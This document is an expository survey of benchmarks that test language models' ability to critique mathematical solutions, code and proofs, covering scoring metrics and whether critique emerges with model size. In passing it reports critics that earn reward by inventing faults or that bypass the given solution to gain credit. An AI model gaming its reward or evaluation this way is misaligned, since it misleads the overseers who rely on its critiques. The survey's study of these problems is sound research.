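# What benchmarks show about critique ability across language-model sizes and families

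## What a critique benchmark measures

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model finds the errors in a piece of work, such as a mathematical solution, a computer program or a chain of reasoning. Usually another language model wrote the work, and the people who built the test already know whether it is right. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical item. A pack of four razors costs 4 dollars, the shop gives a second pack free with the first, and Heather has a 2-dollar coupon. What does each razor cost if Heather takes two packs? The solution counts both packs at full price, subtracts the coupon from 8 dollars to get 6, and divides by eight razors to get 75 cents each. A critique of this solution points out that the second pack was free, so Heather paid only 2 dollars for the eight razors, or 25 cents each, and concludes that the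 answer is incorrect.

The critique is the written account of what is wrong, and the verdict is the closing judgement, correct or incorrect. The critic is the model that judges the work, and the author model is the model that wrote it. Papers often call the author model the generator, solver or policy. Google's PaLM-2-L filled both roles in the razor example, so that example is a case of self-critique.

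Interest in AI critics comes largely from the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems as they take on harder work that fewer people can judge. The problem already arises in competition mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level training to find errors in model-written solutions. The annotators hesitated so much over problems they were unsure how to solve that the team gave them reference solutions. The team still discarded about 30% of the model-written solutions, mostly because the annotators could not agree. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) note in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* that proof assistants, which check formal proofs mechanically, cannot process solutions in ordinary prose.

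A good critique leaves a human with less to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a specific claim plus a witness, which is evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a checker with limited time can confirm. Someone who couldn't audit a whole proof may still be able to confirm that one line divides by zero. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that reviewing the faults a critic has named is easier than finding them from scratch. Critiques only save this work if the critic finds real faults.

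### What the critic has to produce

A verdict on the whole answer is the easiest thing to score, because a program can compare it with a known label. Luo and colleagues have the critic write an analysis first but score only the verdict, on the ground that accurate reasoning and accurate conclusions tend to go together. That may be true on average, but there are many exceptions. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a human review of critiques from a benchmark that scores verdicts. The verdict matched the label in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26% of all the critiques were poor despite a matching verdict, so nearly one in three correct verdicts came with a poor critique.

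Newer models still sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 888 model-written proofs to leading models of mid-2026 and scored the results twice, once on the verdict alone and once on the reasons as well. Counting the reasons lowered the average share of flawed proofs caught by 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, found the same problem in open-weight models, which often gave faulty reasoning for a correct yes-or-no answer. The problem can also undermine training. Shao and colleagues note that a critic rewarded only for predicting the right score can earn full reward while inventing faults.

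A benchmark's labels can be wrong. Many benchmarks count a solution as correct when its final answer is correct, but a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions with correct final answers, and the experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of the solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. A benchmark that labels solutions by their final answers penalizes a critic for correctly pointing out these errors. Expert labels are better but not perfect. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes proofs that annotators had passed as correct and in which a critic then found critical errors.

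A critic is less likely to succeed by luck when it must locate the error. In the first-error task, the solution is divided into numbered steps, and the critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues stop at the earliest error because later steps are hard to label. If one step finds that x is 2 when x is really 3, the algebra after it may be valid but use the wrong value. Kong and colleagues object that the earliest error may be trivial. Model-written proofs often contain a minor notation error well before the gap that invalidates them, so their experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. A critic that passed over the notation error and found the fatal gap would fail a first-error test. A step number also doesn't show whether the critic understood what was wrong with the step.

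A benchmark that asks for written critiques needs a way to grade them. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to score each critique from 1 to 10 against a reference critique that human experts had revised and that stands for an 8. GPT-4's scores followed human judgement closely when it had the references but were much less reliable without them. Kong and colleagues use another model, gpt-oss-120b, to compare each critique with experts' notes, and its grades agree with the experts' own 96.7% of the time. The weak point is presumably the notes, because a grader that relies on them has no good way to give a critic credit for finding a real flaw that the annotators missed.

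A benchmark can also score a critique by the correction it leads to. Tang and colleagues have the critic write a critique and then a corrected solution, and they score the corrected solution. A vague or mistaken critique should lead to a worse correction, and nobody has to grade the critique's text. However, the critic can ignore the solution it was given, solve the problem from scratch and still get credit. Tang and colleagues tuned their prompt and added a later check to limit this. To the extent that critics still do it, the score reflects solving ability, which is how often a model gets the underlying problems right when it answers them itself.

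### How the scores work

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is a poor score for a critic, because it depends on how much of the work happens to be flawed. Most recent benchmarks start from two separate rates and then combine them:

- catch rate = flawed solutions that the critic flags ÷ all flawed solutions
- acceptance rate = correct solutions that the critic accepts ÷ all correct solutions
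- balanced accuracy = (catch rate + acceptance rate) ÷ 2
- balanced F1 = 2 × catch rate × acceptance rate ÷ (catch rate + acceptance rate)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it lies closer to the lower one and is zero if either rate is zero. Suppose four critics judge a benchmark of 100 solutions, 60 correct and 40 flawed.

| Critic | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
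|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accepts 54 of the 60, catches 20 of the 40 | 90% | 50% | 74% | 70% | 64% |

The critic in the top row never finds an error and still gets 60% accuracy. The critic in the bottom row does find errors. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%, and its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.64. Balanced F1 is lower because it penalizes the gap between the two rates, which makes it the better measure when critics tend to approve nearly everything.

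Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, but *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it balanced F1 to distinguish it from the ordinary F1 score of statistics. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) uses the ordinary F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed. Ordinary F1 does not directly count correct solutions that the critic accepts. The two scores differ greatly for a critic that rejects everything, which gets an ordinary F1 of 57% in the example above. On *CriticBench*, where 51.63% of the responses are wrong, such a critic would score about 68%. With worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 among the models tested did better.

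*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical measure called verifier gain. This is the share of correct answers among those the critic accepts, minus the share correct before filtering. The critic in the bottom row accepts 54 correct solutions and 20 flawed ones, which raises the share correct from 60% to 73%, a gain of 13 points. The gain depends on the author model as much as on the critic. If 95% of the answers are right to begin with, no critic can gain more than 5 points.

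### What guessing would score

When a critic judges whole answers, a coin toss would score 50% on every balanced metric. A critic can score below 50% on balanced F1 and still do better than chance. For example, one that accepts 95% of correct work and catches 20% of flawed work has a balanced accuracy of 57.5% but a balanced F1 of only 33%. Balanced F1 scores this low usually mean that the critic accepts too many answers.

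Random guessing scores far lower on the first-error task. As Kim and colleagues explain, a flawed solution counts as caught only if the first step flagged is the one that the annotators marked. In the four parts of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, flawed solutions average between 5.3 and 8.9 steps. A guesser who says "no error" half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would accept half the correct solutions but name the right step in only about 6% to 9% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of roughly 10% to 16%. Errors cluster in the early steps, so a guesser who knew this could do somewhat better. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless set random guessing at 50% for the first-error task too, which is much too high, because a critic could score well below 50% and still be far better than a guesser.

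Unreadable output is a smaller complication. It matters most for weak models, which may reach their length limit without giving a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts such a case as half a "correct" and half an "incorrect", which moves the model's score toward chance. Lu and colleagues exclude such cases.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Papers differ in which outcome they call "positive". Zhou and colleagues use the term for correct work, so their true positive rate is the acceptance rate and their true negative rate is the catch rate. Lu and colleagues follow the same convention, under which a false positive is a flawed solution that the critic accepted. Shao and colleagues also mean this when they complain of high false-positive rates in proof checking. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with AI assistance,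 reverses the convention, so a false positive is a needless objection and the more dangerous false negative is a flaw the critic misses. Both usages are reasonable, since the first treats the critic as a judge of correctness and the second as a detector of errors. But a "low false positive rate" means that the critic accepts few flawed solutions under the first convention and that it raises few needless objections under the second.

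### The critics, and three benchmarks with one name

Most of the critics in these comparisons are general models prompted to act as critics, without special training in criticism. Some are base models, trained only to predict text. Since base models follow instructions poorly, Lin and colleagues show them worked examples in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models have been further trained to do what a user asks, and reasoning models have learned to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers often compare sizes within a model family, meaning models from one developer and generation, such as Qwen3. They measure size in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

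Trained critics are models fine-tuned to write critiques or verdicts. Auto-J and UltraCM, each with 13 billion parameters, are early examples. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and writes no critique. To use one in the first-error task, researchers choose a threshold and take the first step that scores below it as the first error. Pandit and colleagues question what such scores mean, because these models often learn to estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, which an incorrect step can also do.

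The benchmarks are easy to mix up because three of them have shared a name. Luo and colleagues called theirs CriticBench in 2023, and Lin and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated one in 2024. Lan and colleagues also used the name at first, then changed it to CriticEval. The three use different measures, so their scores are not interchangeable. The 2023 CriticBench uses the accuracy of verdicts, the 2024 one uses ordinary F1, and CriticEval uses several measures, including the correlation between a critic's scores and human scores.

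## Whether critique appears only in large models

Luo and colleagues concluded from their 2023 benchmark that critique is an emergent ability, a hypothesis they credit to a blog post by Eric Jang. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores stay near chance up to a certain model size and then rise well above chance, so the scores of small models can't be used to predict those of large ones. If critique worked this way, small models would be useless for checking work, and experiments on them would reveal little about how good a large critic could be.

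In studies from 2022 to 2024, larger models were usually better critics. But the jump that Luo and colleagues saw came from a benchmark whose items would tend to produce one, and later small models are better critics than we would expect if critique ability appeared only in large models.

### Critiques of summaries at OpenAI

A year before the emergence claim, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how critiques change with model size in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Their models summarised one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and then criticised the summary. In one example, the narrator thanks "king Steve", a character from the video game Minecraft. The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game.

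These critics were five pretrained models that the team fine-tuned to imitate summaries and critiques written by human labelers. Each model learned both tasks together, so that any knowledge it used to write summaries should also be available when it critiqued them. Because the models had been pretrained on different data, their parameter counts were a poor basis for comparison. The team ranked them by loss on the fine-tuning data, which measures how badly a model predicts the human-written text. "Larger" in the results therefore means "lower loss", although larger size and lower loss went closely together in models that could be compared directly.

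Labelers then judged whether each model's critiques of its own summaries were helpful. Larger models wrote helpful critiques more often, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Labelers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in more than 30% of the best models'. Even among summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw, critics had more trouble with those by stronger models. A self-critique score therefore depends on both how well a model critiques and how hard its summaries are to criticise, and in this experiment critique skill rose faster than difficulty.

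The best model's critiques also helped labelers find flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in summaries. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. Human critiques were still considerably more helpful.

Saunders and colleagues were cautious about the trend. Their training data contained more critiques of stronger models' summaries, which may have favored the stronger self-critics, though they thought the effect was minimal. They also tried four tasks that a program can check: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering reading-comprehension questions. Those results were less consistent, and they wrote that they had no strong reason to believe the improvement with size was fundamental. They did think models had only recently become large enough to criticize realistic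 work, which is close to the emergence claim, but they did not identify a threshold.

The team compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. One used the probability that the model assigned to each summary having a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary and a human judged how serious the criticism was. The probabilities picked better summaries than the critiques did, by about the same margin at every model size. This suggests that even the larger models detected flaws that their critiques left out, although the team notes that the probabilities might reflect a careless labeler's style rather than any particular flaw. The result also varied by task, with written critiques doing better than the probabilities on addition and reading comprehension.

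### The benchmark behind the claim

Luo and colleagues used general models and answers with known labels. They took grade-school word problems from GSM8K, Python exercises from HumanEval, and questions about popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Five sizes of Google's PaLM-2, from XXS to L, and a version trained further on code produced about 780,000 responses, with 64 attempts at each word problem or factual question and 100 at each programming exercise.

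The team then cut these to about 15,000 by keeping one correct and one incorrect response for each question and author model. For word problems and factual questions, they chose an incorrect response that gave the model's most common wrong answer, because a frequent error is more likely to look convincing. For code, they chose a program that passed the most unit tests while failing at least one. They also favored longer responses and dropped those from the two smallest author models because the quality was so low.

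Finally, the team filtered the questions by difficulty. For each question, they divided the number of right answers by the number of times the most common wrong answer appeared, and kept questions where this ratio was near 1. At a ratio of 1, the author model is as likely to give the most common wrong answer as the right one. Programs have no "most common wrong answer", so for code the team compared the numbers of correct and incorrect programs and removed only the easier exercises.

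| Task | Items | Ratio of right to wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 1,136 | 0.35 to 1.41 |
| Python exercises (HumanEval) | 1,082 | 1 or less |
| Misconception questions (TruthfulQA) | 1,016 | 0.35 to 2.83 |

This left 3,234 items, half of them correct, so guessing scores 50%. The critic models received three to five worked examples and judged every item eight times, and the team scored only the verdicts. When a model gave no readable verdict, the team recorded "correct". Because that is right for half the items, it moves the score of a model that often fails to give a readable verdict toward 50%.

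The models tested as critics came from the PaLM-2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families, with ChatGPT included for reference. On word problems and misconception questions, every base model of medium size or smaller scored close to chance, and only PaLM-2-L did clearly better. On code, even PaLM-2-L scored only 54.14%. Luo and colleagues point out that experienced engineers also find it hard to judge a program without running it.

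The paper interprets this result as support for emergence, but only one model scored above chance, which is weak evidence for a sudden jump. The same result could be the start of a gradual rise. The number of parameters at which the rise happened is also unknown, because Google did not publish the sizes of the PaLM-2 models.

### Small critics, large authors and self-critique

Luo and colleagues also had each size of PaLM-2 judge the answers of every other size. Larger critics were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, which the team attributes to small models making more obvious errors. This agrees with Saunders and colleagues' finding that stronger models' answers are harder to criticise. Whether a model can criticise therefore depends partly on whose work it is judging.

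When models critiqued their own answers, on the diagonal of the grid, the results differed by task. Self-critique improved with size on word problems, but at every size it was poor on code and near guessing on misconception questions. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model that answers a misconception question wrongly usually holds the false belief itself, so rereading the answer doesn't reveal the error. Arithmetic slips are easier to notice on rereading.

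PaLM-2-L beat guessing on the misconception task overall, but not when it critiqued its own answers. Its advantage presumably came from critiquing smaller models' answers, so it looks less like a general skill that appears at a certain size.

Even imperfect self-critique improved accuracy. Each model attempted a question 64 times and, if the attempts disagreed enough, discarded the answers it judged incorrect before a majority vote. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. The gains were small, though there was little room for improvement.

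### How the choice of items could make a threshold

The selection suited the team's purpose of separating strong models from weak ones, but it is much less suitable for finding the shape of the curve between them.

To see why, suppose that a critic judges a solution by solving the problem itself and accepting the solution if the answers match. Let p be the probability that the critic reaches the right answer, and w the probability that it reaches the same wrong answer as the flawed solution. It accepts a correct solution with probability p and rejects a flawed one with probability 1 − w. On a benchmark that is half correct, its expected score is

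accuracy = (p + 1 − w) ÷ 2 = 50% + (p − w) ÷ 2

So the critic beats guessing only to the extent that it is more likely to choose the right answer than that particular wrong one. The selection reduces this advantage, because choosing the most common wrong answer makes w as large as it can be for the author model, and keeping questions with a ratio near 1 makes p and w nearly equal. Some invented numbers show the effect.

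| Critic and question | p | w | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling critic, ordinary question | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Middling critic, selected question | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Weak critic, selected question | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Strong critic, selected question | 80% | 10% | 85% |

The middling critic's ability shows in its score on the ordinary question. On the selected question, it scores the same as the weak critic, although it solves the problem four times as often. Only a critic clearly better than the author model scores above 50%. A plot of these scores against model size would be flat from the weak to the middling model and then rise steeply, even if the underlying ability had grown smoothly.

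This result fits the published pattern quite well. The answers came from PaLM-2 models of sizes S, M and L, and only the largest of the three did clearly better than chance as a critic. Excluding answers from the family's two smallest models probably widened the gap between large and small critics, because a small critic had the best chance of catching the obvious errors in those answers.

Critics can also notice a misread sentence or a bad multiplication without solving the problem again, in which case the formula no longer holds. But Luo and colleagues have some evidence that the filter matters. When they tested PaLM-2 critics on questions they had not filtered by difficulty, accuracy rose with the ratio of right to wrong answers and with the model's certainty. The filter removed the questions on which critics did best. The formula also ties critique closely to solving ability, a connection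 that Lin and colleagues tested more directly with their own CriticBench.

Some of the low scores in the size comparison may also reflect trouble with the prompt, because the comparison used base models from 2023, which follow instructions poorly.

### Steady improvement across nine tasks

A year later, in CriticEval, Lan and colleagues concluded instead that critique improves steadily as the number of parameters increases. They tested 35 models, many of them trained to follow instructions, on translation, general chat, question answering, summarisation, harmlessness, two forms of mathematics and two of programming. The scores below are GPT-4's ratings of the written feedback, out of 10.

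| Model family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat | 13 billion | 3.70 | 70 billion | 4.12 |
| Qwen Chat | 14 billion | 4.81 | 72 billion | 5.57 |
| InternLM2 Chat | 7 billion | 5.20 | 20 billion | 6.03 |

The larger model in each family scored higher, but by less than a point. The differences between families were bigger. InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters scored more than a point above Llama-2 with 70 billion, and it nearly matched GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 5.21. A size threshold based on the Llama-2 models would therefore be wrong for InternLM2.

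A rating from 1 to 10 has no chance level, so these scores can't show whether the small critics were better than guessing, but CriticEval's other measure can. The critics also gave each response a numerical score, and Lan and colleagues calculated how closely the ranking by those scores followed human judgement, with 0 for no relation and 100 for perfect agreement. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters reached 30.61, and the version with 70 billion reached 32.79. Luo and colleagues had found the Llama-2 base models close to guessing, but here the 13-billion chat model did modestly better than guessing, and five times as many parameters added very little. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say how much of the difference came from chat training and how much from easier material.

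Some of the difference in critique scores surely came from the material being critiqued. Averaged over all the models, written feedback scored 4.92 on the five language tasks and 3.19 on mathematics and code. The lowest score was 2.77, for programs presented without their execution results. Critics also scored higher on low-quality responses (5.14) than on high-quality ones (4.66). Human annotators classed 75% of the errors in the low-quality responses as obvious and 48% of those in the high-quality responses as subtle. Small models will therefore look like worse critics on a benchmark built from high-quality responses than on one built from low-quality responses.

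Lan and colleagues also compared three models trained to critique, each with 13 billion parameters, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Auto-J scored 4.21 against Llama-2's 4.12, UltraCM tied with Llama-2, and TigerScore fell behind at 3.31. Only Auto-J agreed with human scores more closely than Llama-2 did. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that critique training let small models significantly outperform the large one. Still, a tie with a model five times larger is a good result for a small critic, and it is hard to reconcile with a fixed minimum size for critique ability.

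### Whether the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) raised a more general objection to emergence in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the way researchers calculate a score can make it jump even when the model improves smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues' main example is arithmetic. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p to the fifth power. Three models that get 50%, 70% and 90% of digits right would then get 3%, 17% and 59% of answers right. Digit accuracy rises in equal steps, but the score appears to jump at the last one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the jump disappeared. They also showed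 that a small test can hide weak ability. With more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

A second kind of jump comes from multiple-choice scoring that gives a model full credit when it assigns the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. On a two-way choice, a model that raises the right option's probability from 30% to 45% still gets no credit, but at 55% it gets full credit. The Brier score, here the squared distance between 1 and the probability of the right option, would reflect both improvements, falling from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under multiple-choice scoring or exact matching.

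The argument about digits applies poorly to a critic's verdict, because a verdict is a single word. The multiple-choice argument applies if the critic always gives its most probable verdict. But Luo and colleagues sampled eight verdicts per item with some randomness and averaged them, so a critic whose probability of a right verdict rose from 30% to 45% would have received at least some credit. Their metric is therefore unlikely to explain much of the threshold. The argument about small tests is a little stronger. A critic that reliably gave the right verdict on 4% of items and chose at random on the rest would score 52%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with about 1,000 items per task, though such a critic would still be very poor.

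The digits argument matters more when the critic has to find the first error. To correctly name step 6, a critic must accept five sound steps and then reject the sixth. If it judges each step correctly 80% of the time, and the judgements are independent, it will succeed 26% of the time. At 90%, it will succeed 53% of the time. Balanced F1 can also make improvement look abrupt, because it is zero if the critic never catches an error. For both reasons, a near-zero score, such as some critics receive on Hard2Verify, may not mean that the critic has no skill.

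There is also evidence that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through pretraining on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when measured by the Brier score or the probability of the correct choice. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that performance on some tasks still jumps when the metric changes. It adds that one screening rule in the original analysis was so strict that four models of increasing size scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have fallen far short of its cutoff. So sudden improvements may well exist in some tasks. For critique, though, the choice of test items seems to explain the 2023 result better than either the metric or a real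 jump does.

### What later small models do

By 2025, evidence from base models also suggested that critique ability develops gradually. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 partly trained versions of the OLMo-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers planted small errors in worked solutions, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue, measuring how often it still reached the right answer. Accuracy rose with pretraining computation, and its correlation with the logarithm of that computation averaged 0.76.

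The experiment tested 240 combinations of a model version and a problem set, using six problem sets. In 231 of these, the model recovered from a planted error at least once. That is a low bar when a set has hundreds or thousands of problems, and a model could also succeed by ignoring the flawed solution and starting again. The test also included no correct solutions, so it did not penalize models for reporting errors where there were none. The steady rise with computation is the stronger finding because it came from base models, where Luo and colleagues had seen a threshold.

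In later comparisons between small models, the smaller one is often the better critic. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, asked critics to judge each step taken by AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release in the Qwen3 family, found the first error 44.4% of the time, against 40.7% for the older Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters. The comparison is unusual because the smaller model had produced a fifth of the work under review. Still, the same 8-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned at length before answering, which can't be an effect of size. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on reasoning about sound recordings, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni outperformed the 7-billion-parameter version from the same generation.

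A useful critic can be even smaller if it is trained on a narrow task. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) tested models with 350 million to 1.7 billion parameters on detecting serious translation errors. Performance improved with size up to about 1 billion parameters, then levelled off. The best model, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reached a correlation of 0.38 with the true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is far from reliable but well above chance, and a model of that size can run on a phone. Critique training has also helped on harder material, as DeepCritic's gains with a 7-billion-parameter model show.

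Size still matters, and every model below a certain size may well be useless as a critic for a particular kind of work. That minimum size rises when the work is harder or comes from a stronger author, and falls with newer models and suitable training, so it is not a property of critique in general. Among the critics that Fan and colleagues tested, performance on the harder tasks dropped the most for the small ones.

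## Finding the wrong step in mathematical solutions and proofs

Researchers have tested language models' critiques more thoroughly on mathematics than on any other kind of work. The tests range from grade-school word problems to olympiad proofs that take an expert more than an hour to grade. Larger models in a family usually find the first wrong step more often than smaller ones on the easier problems. This advantage is less consistent on olympiad proofs, where the prompt and the amount of reasoning can matter more than the number of parameters.

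### ProcessBench and the critics of 2024

Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024. It has 3,400 solutions for the first-error task, with problems from GSM8K (grade-school), MATH (competition) and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The models split their work into paragraphs differently, so the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to divide every solution into steps of similar scope.

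Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three agreed. The first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, so the labels for the hardest problems are the least certain.

In one item, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the incorrect identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and ends with n = 28. The right side should be −cos(180° − θ), and the correct answer is 152. One critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, caught the error by testing the identity at 30°, where one side is the negative of the other.

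The general models had the following balanced F1 scores, averaged over the four problem collections. Each model judged every solution eight times, and the team used its majority answer.

| Model family | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 11.1 | – | – | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.1 | – | – | 52.7 |
| Qwen2 | 13.6 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
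| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.7 | 37.8 | 56.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 19.9 | – | – | 45.5 |

The largest model in each family is the best critic, and scores rise with size except that Qwen2.5-14B (14 billion parameters) scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B. A model's generation matters about as much as its size. Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than Qwen2-72B, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0, twice the score of Llama-3-70B. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which had extra training in mathematics, scored almost 16 points below the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B.

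The smallest critics failed in opposite ways. On the GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted every correct solution but located only 7.7% of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B located 44.4% of the errors but accepted only 6.2% of the correct solutions. Picking a step at random would locate about one error in five, so Llama-3.1-8B located errors better than chance. Both critics got very low balanced F1 scores, 14.3 and 10.9 respectively.

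QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, scored 71.5, which was 22 points above the same-sized Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 10 points above the 72-billion-parameter version. The improvement came from catching more errors. On the MATH problems, QwQ located 78.1% of errors, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its acceptance rate was lower, at 79.3% compared with 95.8%.

Zheng and colleagues described QwQ as competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 61.9. The comparison somewhat favors QwQ because GPT-4o judged each solution only once. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini also judged each solution once and scored 87.9. QwQ came fairly close to o1-mini on GSM8K but scored 29 points lower on OlympiadBench.

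Zheng and colleagues also tested five existing process reward models, which scored between 26.6 and 42.1, below the better general models. The reward models did especially badly on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, scored 70.8 on GSM8K but 21.0 on Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues blame the labels used in training. Math-Shepherd, one of the five, was trained on labels based on estimates of how often a model continuing from a given step would reach the right final answer. These labels depend on which model continues the solution, and they are unreliable on olympiad problems, where models often reach right answers through wrong steps. To test human labels instead, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, a dataset of steps labelled by people. The resulting process reward model scored 56.5, compared with 19.9 for the same Qwen model prompted as a critic and 42.1 for Skywork's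 model, also built on Qwen2.5-Math. So the use of process reward models was not the main problem, if it was a problem at all.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, consider two of ProcessBench's difficulty levels effectively saturated. These are presumably GSM8K and MATH, where o1-mini had already scored 93.2 and 88.9 in 2024. They left the benchmark out of their tests of newer critics. They point out that its problems have been public for years, so a critic may rely on a solution memorized in training instead of checking the one it is given. There seem to be no published ProcessBench scores for the leading models of 2026.

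### Hard2Verify

By 2025, models had become much stronger than the twelve that wrote the solutions in ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify that year to test critics on the work of frontier models. They judged other benchmarks that label every step to be too easy or too artificial. MR-Ben has human labels, but its problems are fairly easy and weak models wrote the answers. For PRMBench, a language model planted errors in correct solutions, which may not resemble the errors models make on their own.

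Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the benchmark keeps 200 of them, with a total of 1,860 steps. The 52 annotators had the official solutions and could use software, but a first grading still took 90 minutes on average. Three rounds of review followed.

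The annotators used a strict standard, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, left out a necessary justification or built on an earlier wrong step. They marked 780 steps as wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were flawless. The critics' reported rates correspond to 42 correct solutions and 158 flawed ones, so the verdict on a single correct solution changes a critic's acceptance rate for correct solutions by more than 2 percentage points.

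Pandit and colleagues tested 23 general models and six process reward models. The scores below are for the first-error task, in which a model catches an error only if it identifies the first wrong step.

| Critic | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6 | 49.4 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.7 | 46.2 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
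| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4 | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0 | 25.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 42.9 | 10.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 97.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, identified the step containing the error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. It found no error in 41 of the 42 correct ones.

Critics on this benchmark usually fail by accepting incorrect work. This is clearest when they have to label every step. In that setting, GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the wrong ones, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% and caught 10%. Nearly all the general models accept a high share of correct steps, and strong and weak critics differ mainly in how many errors they catch.

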